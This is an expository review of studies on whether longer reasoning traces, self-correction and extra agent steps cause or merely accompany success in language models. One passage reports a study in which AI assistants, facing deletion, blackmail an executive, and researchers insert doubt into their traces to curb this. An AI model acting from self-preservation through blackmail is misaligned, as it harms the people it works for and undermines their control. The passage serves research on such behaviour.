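To study self-correction, the researcher can randomly choose half of the prompts and add an instruction to check the answer. The model may not follow the instruction, or it may have checked its answer even without it. If it does follow the instruction, it writes more, and it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The other half of the prompts can include a harmless instruction of similar length, such as to restate the question. This helps separate the effect of checking from the effects of a longer prompt and a longer trace.

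### Lengthening a trace while keeping the answer fixed

In the *U-Space* data, incorrect traces tended to be longer than correct ones, so a score meant to measure a model's uncertainty could predict errors merely by responding to length. *U-Space* tested this with an unusually controlled experiment that lengthened traces without changing the question or the answer.

The researchers tested the model Gemma 4 on 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is. The model first answered with an empty trace. The researchers then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3...") and put the same answer after it. At each of 100 lengths, they checked that the model would still have given that answer.

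Scores that sum a quantity over all tokens rose with length, while scores that average it over tokens fell toward the level of the counting text. For example, if each token of a two-token answer contributes 0.5 to an uncertainty score and each of 1,000 counting tokens contributes 0.01, adding the counting raises the sum from 1 to 11 but lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.01. Scores read at a single position changed little.

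The experiment shows that length changes some uncertainty scores even when the chance of error stays the same. It can't show whether length causes errors, because the answer never changed. Counting is also far more predictable than real reasoning, so the averages would probably fall less in a trace that grew longer naturally.

### Randomly assigned instructions

Sometimes a researcher can encourage a behavior but not enforce it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model couldn't reliably count tokens. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total length hardly changed. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six reasoning models, which followed instructions about their traces less often than instructions about their answers.

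An encouragement design makes use of such imperfect instructions. The researcher randomly assigns the instruction and lets the length vary. Suppose an instruction to think longer raises the mean length from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and accuracy from 60% to 62%. If the instruction affects accuracy only through length, the estimated effect of length is

$$\frac{\text{difference in accuracy}}{\text{difference in mean length}} = \frac{62 - 60}{8 - 4} = 0.5$$

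percentage points per thousand tokens. Statisticians call the instruction an instrument. Comparing runs by their actual lengths would bring difficulty back in as a confounder, but the instruction is unrelated to difficulty because the researcher assigned it at random.

The estimate is an average that gives more weight to runs whose length changed more, provided the instruction never shortens a run. It can be very imprecise. With 2,000 independent runs in each group, its 95% confidence interval would go from about −0.3 to 1.3. If the instruction added 500 tokens instead of 4,000, the interval would be about eight times as wide.

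The weak point is the assumption that the instruction affects accuracy only through length. "Think longer and be careful" might also make the model check its work, which could raise accuracy even at the same length. Suppose better checking raises accuracy by 3 points, while the additional 4,000 tokens alone lower it by 1 point. Accuracy still rises by 2 points, and the estimate is still 0.5 points per thousand tokens, although the true effect of length is −0.25. The mistake can't be detected from the data, because both explanations predict the same four averages.

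*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to change answer length alone. The paper tested seven models on 115 problems, using ordinary prompts, prompts that asked for short answers, and prompts that asked for answers without reasoning. The short answers had to stay under 50 words in mathematics and 10 words in reading comprehension. A ten-word limit leaves little room for any reasoning, so it changes what the model does as well as how much it writes.

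Alex Bogdan's *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) used an encouragement design to study whether reasoning hurts on questions that have no knowable answer, such as long-range forecasts. Seven models answered 31 such questions, where the correct response was "cannot be determined", and 14 ordinary questions for comparison. Each model answered each question five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps.

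In the analysis by actual number of steps, more reasoning appeared to help on the unanswerable questions relative to the ordinary ones (coefficient +0.42). Using the assigned instruction as an instrument reversed the sign, to −0.53 (95% interval −0.86 to −0.20).

However, the instructions differed in more than length. The longest one also told the model to consider "multiple angles", and any request to reason step by step may suggest that the question has an answer. The pattern of results fits this explanation:

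| Instruction | Correct on unanswerable questions | Average steps in a pilot with one small model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% | 1 |
| At most 3 steps | 66.5% | 5 |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% | 10 |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% | 15 |
| Step by step, no limit | 62.1% | 7 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first request to reason, and the next ten steps lowered it by only about 2 more points. Accuracy was lowest under the instruction that set no limit, though in the pilot that instruction produced only half as many steps as the 15-step one. Being asked to reason may therefore matter more than the length of the reasoning.

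The comparison between instructions doesn't depend on the assumption. An operator deciding whether to tell a model to reason about such questions can use the drop in accuracy, whatever caused it.

### When forced behavior differs from chosen behavior

The main objection to these experiments is that a behavior may have different effects when it is forced than when the model chooses it. For example, a model may choose to continue because it has noticed an error, but have nothing left to check when it is forced to continue. The experiment would then correctly measure the effect of forcing the behavior but reveal little about ordinary runs.

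Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found signs of this problem in rewritten traces. They ran 335 wordier rewrites through a procedure that accepts or rejects each token according to how likely a model is to write it. The procedure rejected every rewrite at the first token, even those the same model had written in response to a different prompt. This shows only that the openings were unusual for the model, but an unnatural opening may also affect what follows.

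*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) calls an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. The paper compares the two in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that a company executive plans to delete it, and finds compromising information about him. Some models blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the models' traces.

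Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from other models or the same model's other traces, had effects close to zero. The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences and picked those with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. About a quarter of the off-policy sentences had no visible effect even on the text right after them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

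Resampling therefore answers much of the objection, since the model itself wrote the new text in that context. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the intended meaning. A resampled expression of doubt may mention a specific flaw in the plan, while a handwritten one is more general, so the extra content could account for part of resampling's larger effect.

Removing an idea from a trace is harder than adding one, because the model may generate it again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the trace. If a researcher removes a sentence only once and the model repeats the idea, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the sentence didn't matter.

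Resampling takes a lot of compute. The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so taking 100 continuations at every sentence would require about 288,000. Neither resampling nor comparing repeated runs can show what happens at lengths the model never produces on its own.

Wang and Reid also avoided unnatural text, by pairing short and long runs that answered the same question and followed the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer runs were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate. But Wang and Reid did not assign the lengths, so an unmeasured cause could still affect both length and accuracy.

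The best intervention is the one closest to the change someone plans to make. An operator who wants to insert "Wait" into every trace needs to know what forced continuation does, however unnatural it is. A developer who wants to train a model to write shorter traces needs a different experiment, because training may also change how the model reasons. The most direct test is to train several copies of the model, half of them with a penalty on length, and compare the two groups' success rates on the same tasks.

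## What remains of the correlations when the task is held fixed

Some studies compare runs on the same task without manipulating the model's behavior. This takes less work than an experiment and rules out more alternative explanations than a pooled comparison. Within a task, longer traces still tend to be wrong more often, and traces in which the model corrects itself tend to be right more often. Coding agents that solve a task take more steps than those that fail it, although failed runs are longer when all tasks are pooled. The strength of the evidence from each result depends on what else differed between the runs.

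### Trace length

Feng and colleagues took their mathematics questions from HARP, a collection of US competition problems at six difficulty levels, and their science questions from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. After they subtracted each question's averages, shorter traces were still more accurate for most of the ten models in both subjects. Difficulty therefore can't fully explain why long traces fail more often.

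In mathematics, the correlations were most consistently significant on hard questions, at levels 4 to 6. Results on easier questions were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the answer to an easy question in many ways, which weakens any link between a trace's features and its result. They omitted level 1, the easiest, because fewer than 100 traces remained after they dropped the questions that a model always or never solved.

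They show the correlations on a color scale without giving numbers, so the direction of the relationship is clearer than its strength. With 2,000 traces, a correlation of 0.044 would be significant at the 5% level. In a simpler comparison, they split each question's traces into a shorter and a longer half. For both models shown, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 8B, the shorter half was more accurate at every difficulty level, but the varying temperatures mentioned earlier could explain some of the difference.

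An average slope can also hide a curved relationship between length and accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* used 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers grouped questions by the model's own pass rate and measured length relative to the correct answers. On partly solvable questions, with pass rates above 25% and up to 75%, accuracy peaked when a trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much shorter or much longer. On easier and harder questions, accuracy varied little with length.

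The earlier problem of setting the scale by the correct answers alone is minor here, because each partly solvable question has at least 17 correct answers out of 64. A bigger concern is that the partly solvable group contained only 20 to 82 questions, depending on the model and dataset, while the easy group contained 396 to 1,218.

The curves for the easy questions are flat partly because they include questions that a model always answers correctly, which made up 94% of Qwen3-8B's easy questions on GSM8K. The relationship could also be as strong for easy questions as for harder ones when measured in odds, since doubling the odds of success raises a 50% pass rate to 67% but a 95% pass rate only to 97%.

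The best length may also differ between questions with the same pass rate. The researchers built a training method on this idea. For each question, it samples 16 answers, compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half, and rewards whichever length did better. Sixteen answers give only a rough indication of which length is better. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a random eight of the 16, it favored the same length in only about three quarters of the cases where the full set had favored one.

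Even so, the method improved average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points over training for correctness alone, while using 8% to 11% fewer tokens. A developer who relied on the average correlation might have rewarded short answers on every question, including those where longer answers did better.

### People and models on the same puzzles

Wang compared the time people spend on a problem with the length of models' traces. On the visual puzzles described earlier, the slope of people's success on log time was +0.24 within puzzles (successful attempts were longer) and −0.54 between puzzles (people succeeded less often on puzzles that took longer).

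Six reasoning models attempted the same collection of puzzles, and their failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones on the same puzzle. In the pooled runs, failed traces were 2.2 times as long. Holding the puzzle fixed removed about two thirds of the gap on a log scale. Unlike the slopes for people, the models' slopes were negative both within and between puzzles, so pooling exaggerated the link between length and failure.

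Wang repeated the analysis on two other tasks, one involving intuitive reasoning about short descriptions of physical and social situations and the other involving yes-or-no judgments about relations. A positive slope in this table means that successful attempts were longer.

| Task | Slope for people | Slope for models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.24 | −0.27 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 (not significant) | −0.33 |
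| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 |

The relational task is an exception, because the models' successful traces were longer too. This result is fragile, since each model made only five to eight errors.

In a second analysis of the relational task, the models' slope was −0.50 instead. This analysis combined people and models in one regression, with a single term for each problem. Of its 13,888 observations, 13,540 came from people, so each problem's term mostly reflected how long people took. If a problem is hard for models but not for people, its term doesn't account for the models' long traces, and the regression attributes the extra length to their failures. This brings difficulty back as a confounder, so the separate slopes in the table are the better within-task comparison.

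People's failed attempts may be shorter because some people give up. People answer the puzzles by drawing on a grid, and Wang counted their edits. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the slope, from +0.24 to +0.13. The slope was also steeper on the hardest puzzles (+0.32) than on the easiest (+0.13), which would be expected if people give up more often on hard puzzles.

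However, the data don't identify the participants. More patient or more able people may spend longer on a puzzle and also solve it more often, which would produce a positive slope even if extra time did not help.

The comparison between models has the same weakness, because each model attempted each puzzle only once. Among the four models with the most scored runs, success rates ranged from 5% to 20%. The negative slope could be partly due to models writing more on puzzles that are unusually hard for them. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing repeated runs of one model. They also found that failed traces were longer, though on mathematics and science questions.

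### Checking, correcting and expressing doubt

Reasoning models often recheck what they have written. Sometimes they find and fix an error, and sometimes they only repeat a calculation that was already right. Studies that count these behaviors differently can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether self-correction correlates with success.

Feng and colleagues measured the review ratio, the share of a trace's text that checks, restates or withdraws earlier material without making progress. A language model labeled each passage after seeing the five passages before and after it. In 30 traces that the researchers labeled themselves, about 64% of the text was review, and the labeling model missed about a sixth of it.

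Among traces answering the same question, those with a lower review ratio were more accurate for most models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more accurate. On the science questions, the link between review and accuracy was less consistent once the researchers separated the questions by difficulty.

A better predictor was the share of steps that belonged to abandoned attempts, which Feng and colleagues call the failed-step fraction. To calculate it, they had Claude 3.7 turn each trace into a diagram of steps and mark the failed ones. Traces with a lower fraction were more accurate for all ten models, including Claude 3.7, in both subjects. Long traces and traces with frequent review may therefore fail more often because they often contain abandoned attempts.

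Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, reached a more favorable conclusion about self-correction. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models, some of which can also process images, with 3 to 9 billion parameters each. They used GPT-4o to identify which of nine behaviors appeared in each trace. Their main measure, lift, is the accuracy of traces with a behavior minus the accuracy of traces without it.

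The headline figures pool all the questions and models of each type, so they do not control for the question. Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for it in a smaller analysis by comparing traces of the same problem. They sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems, using versions of Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning training. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Behavior | All text-only traces pooled | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
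|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Testing hypotheses | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Well-calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

Self-correction still correlates with success when the question is held fixed. Expressing uncertainty no longer predicts failure in the reasoning version, which suggests that the pooled correlation arose largely because models express more doubt on hard questions. But the pooled column covers eight models and three sets of questions, so some of the difference between the columns could come from the different models and datasets.

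GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled the traces, which is a problem that holding the question fixed doesn't solve. It may have been more likely to label a change of mind a correction when the final answer was right. The risk is greater for calibrated confidence, which means that the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. A confident trace is easier to call overconfident once the judge knows that the answer is wrong. In the pooled text data, 99.6% of the traces labeled as having calibrated confidence were correct, compared with 20.0% of the rest. This gap suggests that the label partly restates the outcome. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the correct answer from the judge, though a capable judge might still work it out.

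The lift of self-correction also depends on how often the model makes mistakes, because it can only correct a mistake it has made. Suppose a model makes no mistake in half of its runs on a question, and 95% of those succeed. In a quarter of the runs it makes a mistake and corrects it, and 80% succeed. In the other quarter it makes a mistake and doesn't correct it, and 5% succeed. Runs without a correction then succeed 65% of the time, so self-correction has a lift of +15 points.

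If the model makes no mistake in 80% of runs and the other two groups shrink to 10% each, traces without a correction succeed 85% of the time. The lift is now −5 points, even though correcting a mistake raises the chance of success as much as before.

Two pooled results from Nyandwi and colleagues fit this explanation. Among traces with at least one detected failure, self-correction was associated with a 39-point higher chance of a correct answer, far more than the increase across all traces. On mathematics questions with images, the increase fell from 30.0 points for a model with 2 billion parameters to 5.9 points for one with 32 billion, perhaps because larger models make fewer mistakes that need correcting.

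These results are compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding about review. Nyandwi and colleagues recorded whether a trace contained any correction, whereas the review ratio also counts checks that find nothing. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified 277,534 reasoning steps and concluded that models rarely make a substantive revision when they check their work after reaching an answer. A trace could therefore have a high review ratio without containing any correction.

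The timing of corrections may also matter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 100 runs of Qwen3-8B on each of 60 competition problems. They looked for backtracking, where the model withdraws a conclusion, redoes a derivation or abandons an approach. Correct traces often contained early, isolated backtracking, while incorrect traces had more late, clustered backtracking. On the 2024 problems, about 4% to 5% of the segments in the last twentieth of a correct trace contained moderate or severe backtracking, compared with 21% to 25% in incorrect traces.

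These figures compare traces at the same relative position, which controls for total length but not for difficulty. The main comparisons pool the problems, so hard problems could produce both late backtracking and wrong answers. Each problem was run 100 times, so the data are well suited to comparing runs of the same problem.

Wang held the problem fixed when comparing how often failed and successful traces expressed doubt. He counted phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", and also adjusted for the model and the length of the trace. Failed traces had 0.43 more of these phrases per 1,000 characters on the visual puzzles, but the difference was not significant on the relational task.

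Wang also counted explicit corrections such as "scratch that" and found no significant link between them and success on either task. Searching for fixed phrases misses corrections that are worded differently, so this null result is weak evidence against the positive result for self-correction. As before, each model ran only once per problem, so extra hedging could mean that a problem was unusually hard for that model.

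### Steps taken by coding agents

In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, all 19 coding agents took more steps on average when they failed than when they succeeded, by 14% to 112%. Majgaonkar and colleagues had earlier found that failed coding runs are longer.

Comparing runs within each task gave the opposite result. On the 416 contested tasks, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps, 11% more than the 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%), far more than chance would produce.

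Each agent ran only once per task, so the comparison is between different agents, and the stronger ones may take more steps. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that more steps help or that task difficulty had been hiding the benefit.

An invented example with two agents shows that both of the study's findings can arise in this way. Each agent always takes the same number of steps on a given kind of task, and that number has no effect on success.

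| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 40 steps, solves 90% | 60 steps, solves 50% |
| Weak agent | 30 steps, solves 60% | 50 steps, solves 10% |

With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the strong agent averages 57 steps when it fails and 47 when it succeeds. The weak agent averages 44 and 33. Both agents' failures are longer on average because a larger share of them are on hard tasks. But on tasks that only one agent solves, the successful run is longer 88% of the time, because it usually comes from the strong agent, which takes more steps.

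Other results from Mehtiyev and Assunção make this explanation plausible. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of +0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (+0.50). Reading code and running tests both take steps. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of tasks, while one built on the newer Claude 4 Sonnet typically waited until about the ninth or tenth step and solved 70%. These habits varied little with the size of the change a task required, so the number of steps partly reflects which agent was running.

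Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest watching for early editing as a sign of failure, because they consider it more reliable than length. Task difficulty probably doesn't explain these correlations, because the agents attempted nearly the same 500 tasks. The underlying language model's ability could still explain them, since a better model may both read more before editing and write better code. One agent solved 78% of tasks with almost no testing, so testing is not always necessary for a high success rate.

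The data would allow a better comparison, with a term for each agent as well as each task:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \mu_i + \gamma x_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here *y<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if agent *j* solved task *i* and 0 if it failed, and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of steps the agent took. α<sub>j</sub> is the agent's overall ability, μ<sub>i</sub> is how easy the task is for these agents, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is what remains unexplained. The coefficient γ is the change in the chance of success associated with one more step, for a given agent and task.

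If every agent had attempted every task, the researcher could calculate γ by removing both averages from the number of steps:

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{x}_{ij}\, y_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{x}_{ij}^2}$$

where *x̄<sub>i</sub>* is the task's average number of steps, *x̄<sub>j</sub>* is the agent's average and *x̄* is the overall average. The real data have 9,374 of the 9,500 possible runs, so a regression would have to estimate the terms together, but the idea is the same. What counts is whether an agent took more steps than its own habits and the task would lead us to expect.

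In the invented example, the strong agent averages 50 steps, the hard tasks average 55 and the overall average is 45. The expected number of steps for the strong agent on a hard task is therefore 50 + 55 − 45 = 60, which is the number it takes. The same is true of the other three combinations, so no variation remains and the data can't be used to estimate γ. Real agents don't follow this pattern so strictly, so their data should contain some information about γ.

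Even this model doesn't account for an agent's particular strengths and weaknesses, which can confound the comparison. The 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, so the researcher could give each agent a separate term for each project. That would adjust for an agent's weakness on a whole project but not on an individual task.

Comparing agents of similar ability would be a useful check. Two of the agents used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, in different software frameworks and solved 79.2% and 78.3% of the tasks. Their outcomes matched on 93% of tasks, leaving only about 35 where one succeeded and the other failed. Comparing their steps on those tasks would remove most of the difference in ability, but with so few tasks the estimate would be rough, and the frameworks could still affect both steps and success.

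The number of steps also omits much of what an agent does. On one task that needed a one-line fix, an agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and one built on GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent made a single edit, tested it and solved the task. The GPT-4 agent edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

### Why reasoning traces and coding agents differ

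Holding the task fixed changed some of the correlations much more than others.

| Behavior | Tasks pooled | Task held fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length, repeated runs of one model (Feng and colleagues) | Longer traces fail more often | Same direction for most models | Survives |
| Trace length, different models on visual puzzles (Wang) | Failures 2.2 times as long | Failures 31% longer | Shrinks |
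| Self-correction (Nyandwi and colleagues) | +12.4 points | +26.7 points in the reasoning version, +7.8 in the ordinary one | Survives |
| Expressing uncertainty (Nyandwi and colleagues) | −13.9 points | No clear difference in the reasoning version, −9.4 points in the ordinary one | Shrinks |
| Steps taken by coding agents (Mehtiyev and Assunção) | Failures 14% to 112% longer | Successes 11% longer | Reverses |

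The results for traces and coding agents most likely differ because the studies compared different things. Feng and colleagues compared repeated runs of one model, so differences in ability between models could not affect the result. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents whose success rates ranged from 15% to 79%, and the stronger agents tended to read and test more.

When Wang compared different models on the same puzzle, failed traces were longer than successful ones, so success doesn't always go with length in comparisons between models. The direction of the correlation depends partly on whether the models that do well on a task also write or do more.

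How failed runs end could be another reason. Failed runs can be short because they stopped too early, or long because they failed only after a long search. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from five models using tools such as search engines and customer-service systems. Failed runs were longer on three of its four sets of tasks. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, for instance, failed runs averaged 5.2 steps and successful ones 2.7. But on BFCL, a test of using tools over several turns, failed runs averaged 9.6 steps and successful ones 11.5.

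Fan and colleagues attribute this to a rule on BFCL that ends a round whenever the model does something other than call a tool. Their figures pool different tasks and models, so they can't establish the cause, but they show that failed runs aren't longer in every setting. People who give up on a puzzle and coding agents that submit their first patch without testing it may fail quickly for a similar reason.

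Extra steps may also help a coding agent more than extra text helps a reasoning model. A coding agent can learn something new about the software by running a test. A reasoning model without tools gets no new information from outside, and its abandoned attempts stay in the trace, where they may influence what it writes next. Feng and colleagues tested this possibility by deleting the abandoned attempts.

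Running the same coding agent several times on each task would help separate these explanations. If the reversal comes only from differences between agents, an agent's successful runs on a task should not be longer than its failed ones. If they are longer, early stopping or the information gained from extra steps becomes a more likely explanation.

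## Whether the remaining correlations show cause and effect

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times. In 60 runs it starts with a sound approach, finishes after about 4,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 40 it misreads the question, takes about 10,000 tokens and is right only 15% of the time. Long runs do much worse than short ones, and differences in difficulty can't explain this, because there is only one question. But stopping every run at 4,000 tokens would lower accuracy from 60% to 54%, because it would cut off the six runs that recover from the misreading.

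In this example, length is a symptom of the misreading. People often call this reverse causation because the run becomes long after it has gone wrong, but strictly speaking, the misreading causes both the extra text and the wrong answer.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failures in real traces began early, and that the wrong traces then continued for many more segments that were plausible in themselves but built on the original mistake. Most of the extra length therefore came after the failure had started. The extra text may still do harm, for instance by making recovery less likely, but failed traces would be longer even if it did none.

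*ARBOR* (2026) compared runs that hit the token limit with runs that finished, on the same puzzles. The typical cut-off run spent about twice as many tokens as the typical finished run in dead ends, positions from which it could no longer reach a correct solution (5,065 tokens against 2,588 on one set of logic puzzles). Part of this gap exists because runs that hit the limit are long by definition. But the tokens spent on steps with an identifiable error differed by only a few hundred, so most of the gap came from fruitless search.

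Some researchers still interpret the correlation as an effect of length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces from a small model on 30 competition problems, found that accuracy fell steadily with length, and took this to confirm that the additional computation was largely unproductive. That conclusion would not follow even from a comparison within each problem. In the invented example, when the model misreads the problem, only the additional computation ever lets it recover.

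### Choosing the run with the fewest failed steps

Feng and colleagues ran two further tests because their within-question correlations might not be causal. In the first, they sampled 64 runs of each model on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and each GPQA-Diamond question. For each question, they then submitted the run with the lowest failed-step fraction, the shortest length, or the lowest review ratio, or a run picked at random.

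On AIME 2025, choosing runs by failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over random choice, depending on the model. It also helped every model on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing by length or review ratio usually gave smaller gains, and choosing the shortest run did not help GPT-OSS-120B on AIME.

Feng and colleagues describe choosing a run as an intervention and count the gains as causal evidence. But the choice changes only which answer they submit, not any of the 64 runs. In the invented example, submitting the shortest of many runs would raise accuracy from 60% to 90%, even though shortening the runs would lower it. Choosing among finished runs relies on a correlation, so it can work equally well whether the feature used to choose is a cause of correct answers or a symptom of them.

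The test does show that the failed-step fraction can be used to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same question, which the early probes that Bulut re-examined could not do. An operator who already samples many answers could use this measure in practice, because Claude 3.7 identified the failed steps without being given the correct answers.

The error bars understate the uncertainty in the size of the gain, because Feng and colleagues resampled the 64 runs of each problem but not the problems themselves. There were 30 problems, so a gain of 5 to 13 points amounts to between one and a half and four problems.

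### Deleting failed branches from a trace

In the other test, Feng and colleagues changed the traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, and had Claude 3.7 mark where each failed branch, or abandoned attempt, began. They cut each trace at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced with a short summary. They did this for the first and last failed branches, with eight continuations each time. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

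| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised success by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases what the model writes next, even after the model has backtracked.

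This is a real intervention, since it holds the question and all the text before the branch fixed. But all 240 traces had ended in a wrong answer, so each contains a mistake somewhere, and the more of the trace the model continues from, the more likely that text is to include the mistake. Cutting text from the end of a failed trace would therefore tend to help wherever the cut fell, even where nobody had marked a failed branch.

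The experiment lacks a control that deletes a passage of the same length from elsewhere in the trace. Having the model start again from the question alone would also help to interpret the results. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 29.4% of the time after the deletion. If it normally solves 40% of these questions, even the shortened trace lowered its accuracy, but if it normally solves 20%, the remaining text raised it.

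*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) includes runs that start fresh from the question alone. The researchers compared these with continuations of failed traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 problems, cutting each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampling 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they display, success was high from early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. They didn't mark or delete any failed branches, so at least some of the gain that Feng and colleagues found may come simply from cutting earlier.

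The pattern of losses in the table supports Feng and colleagues. Success fell across the failed branches themselves but hardly changed between the end of the first failed branch and the start of the last one, going from 20.9% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 28.1% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. If all text from a failed trace did equal harm, success should have fallen there too. This comparison is rough, because a trace with only one failed branch counts in both rows, which makes the text in between look less harmful than it was.

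For DeepSeek-R1, replacing the failed attempt with a summary gave 85% to 92% of the benefit of deleting it, even though the summary still described the failed attempt. This suggests that the harm comes from the full text of the attempt. However, a summary may also include an explicit statement that an approach failed when the original text did not yet contain one. At GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch, the summary gave less than a fifth of the benefit of deletion.

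Feng and colleagues did not edit any correct traces. A failed attempt can rule out a wrong approach, and runs where this happens are more likely to end correctly and so be missing from this sample. A developer who wants to train a model to abandon fewer attempts needs to know the effect across all runs, which could be much smaller than 8 to 14 points.

### Continuing a trace or starting afresh

In the invented example, a run that is still unfinished after 4,000 tokens has a 15% chance of success, while a fresh run has a 60% chance. Length does not cause the failures, but it is a sign of a bad start, so restarting would help a great deal. Whether restarting would help with real traces depends on how useful it is to continue a partial trace compared with starting a new attempt.

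Bulut measured this with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty. That gives 178 combinations of problem and model, each with one full trace. He cut each trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled at least four continuations of up to 1,024 reasoning tokens. He also started the model afresh on each problem with limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The advantage of a partial trace of *t* tokens is

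$$\text{adv}(t) = p(t; B) - R(t + B)$$

where *p*(*t*; *B*) is the success rate of continuations with *B* more tokens, and *R*(*t* + *B*) is the success rate of fresh runs with the same total. A partial trace of 896 tokens with 1,024 more, for example, competes against a fresh run of 1,920 tokens.

Without the fresh runs, many traces seemed to contain a breakthrough, a point after which most continuations succeeded. Usually this was only the point where the rest of the solution began to fit into 1,024 tokens. When Bulut let Ministral-3's continuations run to 4,096 tokens, those from just 16 tokens also succeeded on such problems.

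He then looked for partial traces that were valuable in themselves. To qualify, a trace needed at least 75% of its continuations to succeed and an advantage of at least 50 percentage points, and fresh runs of 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than 75% of the time. Only one of the 178 combinations had such a trace. This makes these traces look somewhat rarer than they are, because only 51 combinations could have shown one. Of the others, 84 never reached 75% and 43 reached it within the first 16 tokens.

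Yet continuing a trace also beat a fresh start in all nine direct comparisons, with a median advantage of 31 points. The comparisons used Ministral-3's traces in which success became likely only at the last cut. There were 13 of these, and Bulut could match the total number of tokens exactly for nine.

Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. Suppose continuing from 4,096 tokens with 1,024 more succeeds 90% of the time, a fresh run of 5,120 tokens succeeds 60% of the time, and a fresh run of 8,192 tokens also succeeds 90% of the time. Continuing succeeds more often than a fresh run with the same total number of tokens, but a longer fresh run succeeds just as often without the partial trace. In Bulut's data, the longest fresh runs reached the 75% threshold on 11 of the 13 problems. He concludes that accumulated reasoning mostly reduces the number of tokens needed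 for success and seldom makes success possible where it wasn't before.

The comparison also favors the fresh run by giving it back the tokens already spent on the partial trace. An operator in the middle of a run can't recover those tokens, so continuing a good trace is an even better choice than it appears from the nine comparisons.

But Bulut's nine traces entered the comparison only because most of their continuations succeeded. Keeping the text helped in these traces, which were going well. Feng and colleagues selected traces that had failed and found that removing text helped. Neither result measures the text's effect in an average run.

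Bulut set the token limits in the fresh runs, so those runs also provide evidence about the effect of length. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved went from 0% to 79%, excluding problems it could solve almost immediately. Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12%. A limit that saves money with Gemma-4 would prevent Ministral-3 from solving most of the problems it could solve with a higher limit.

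### Imposed and chosen reasoning lengths

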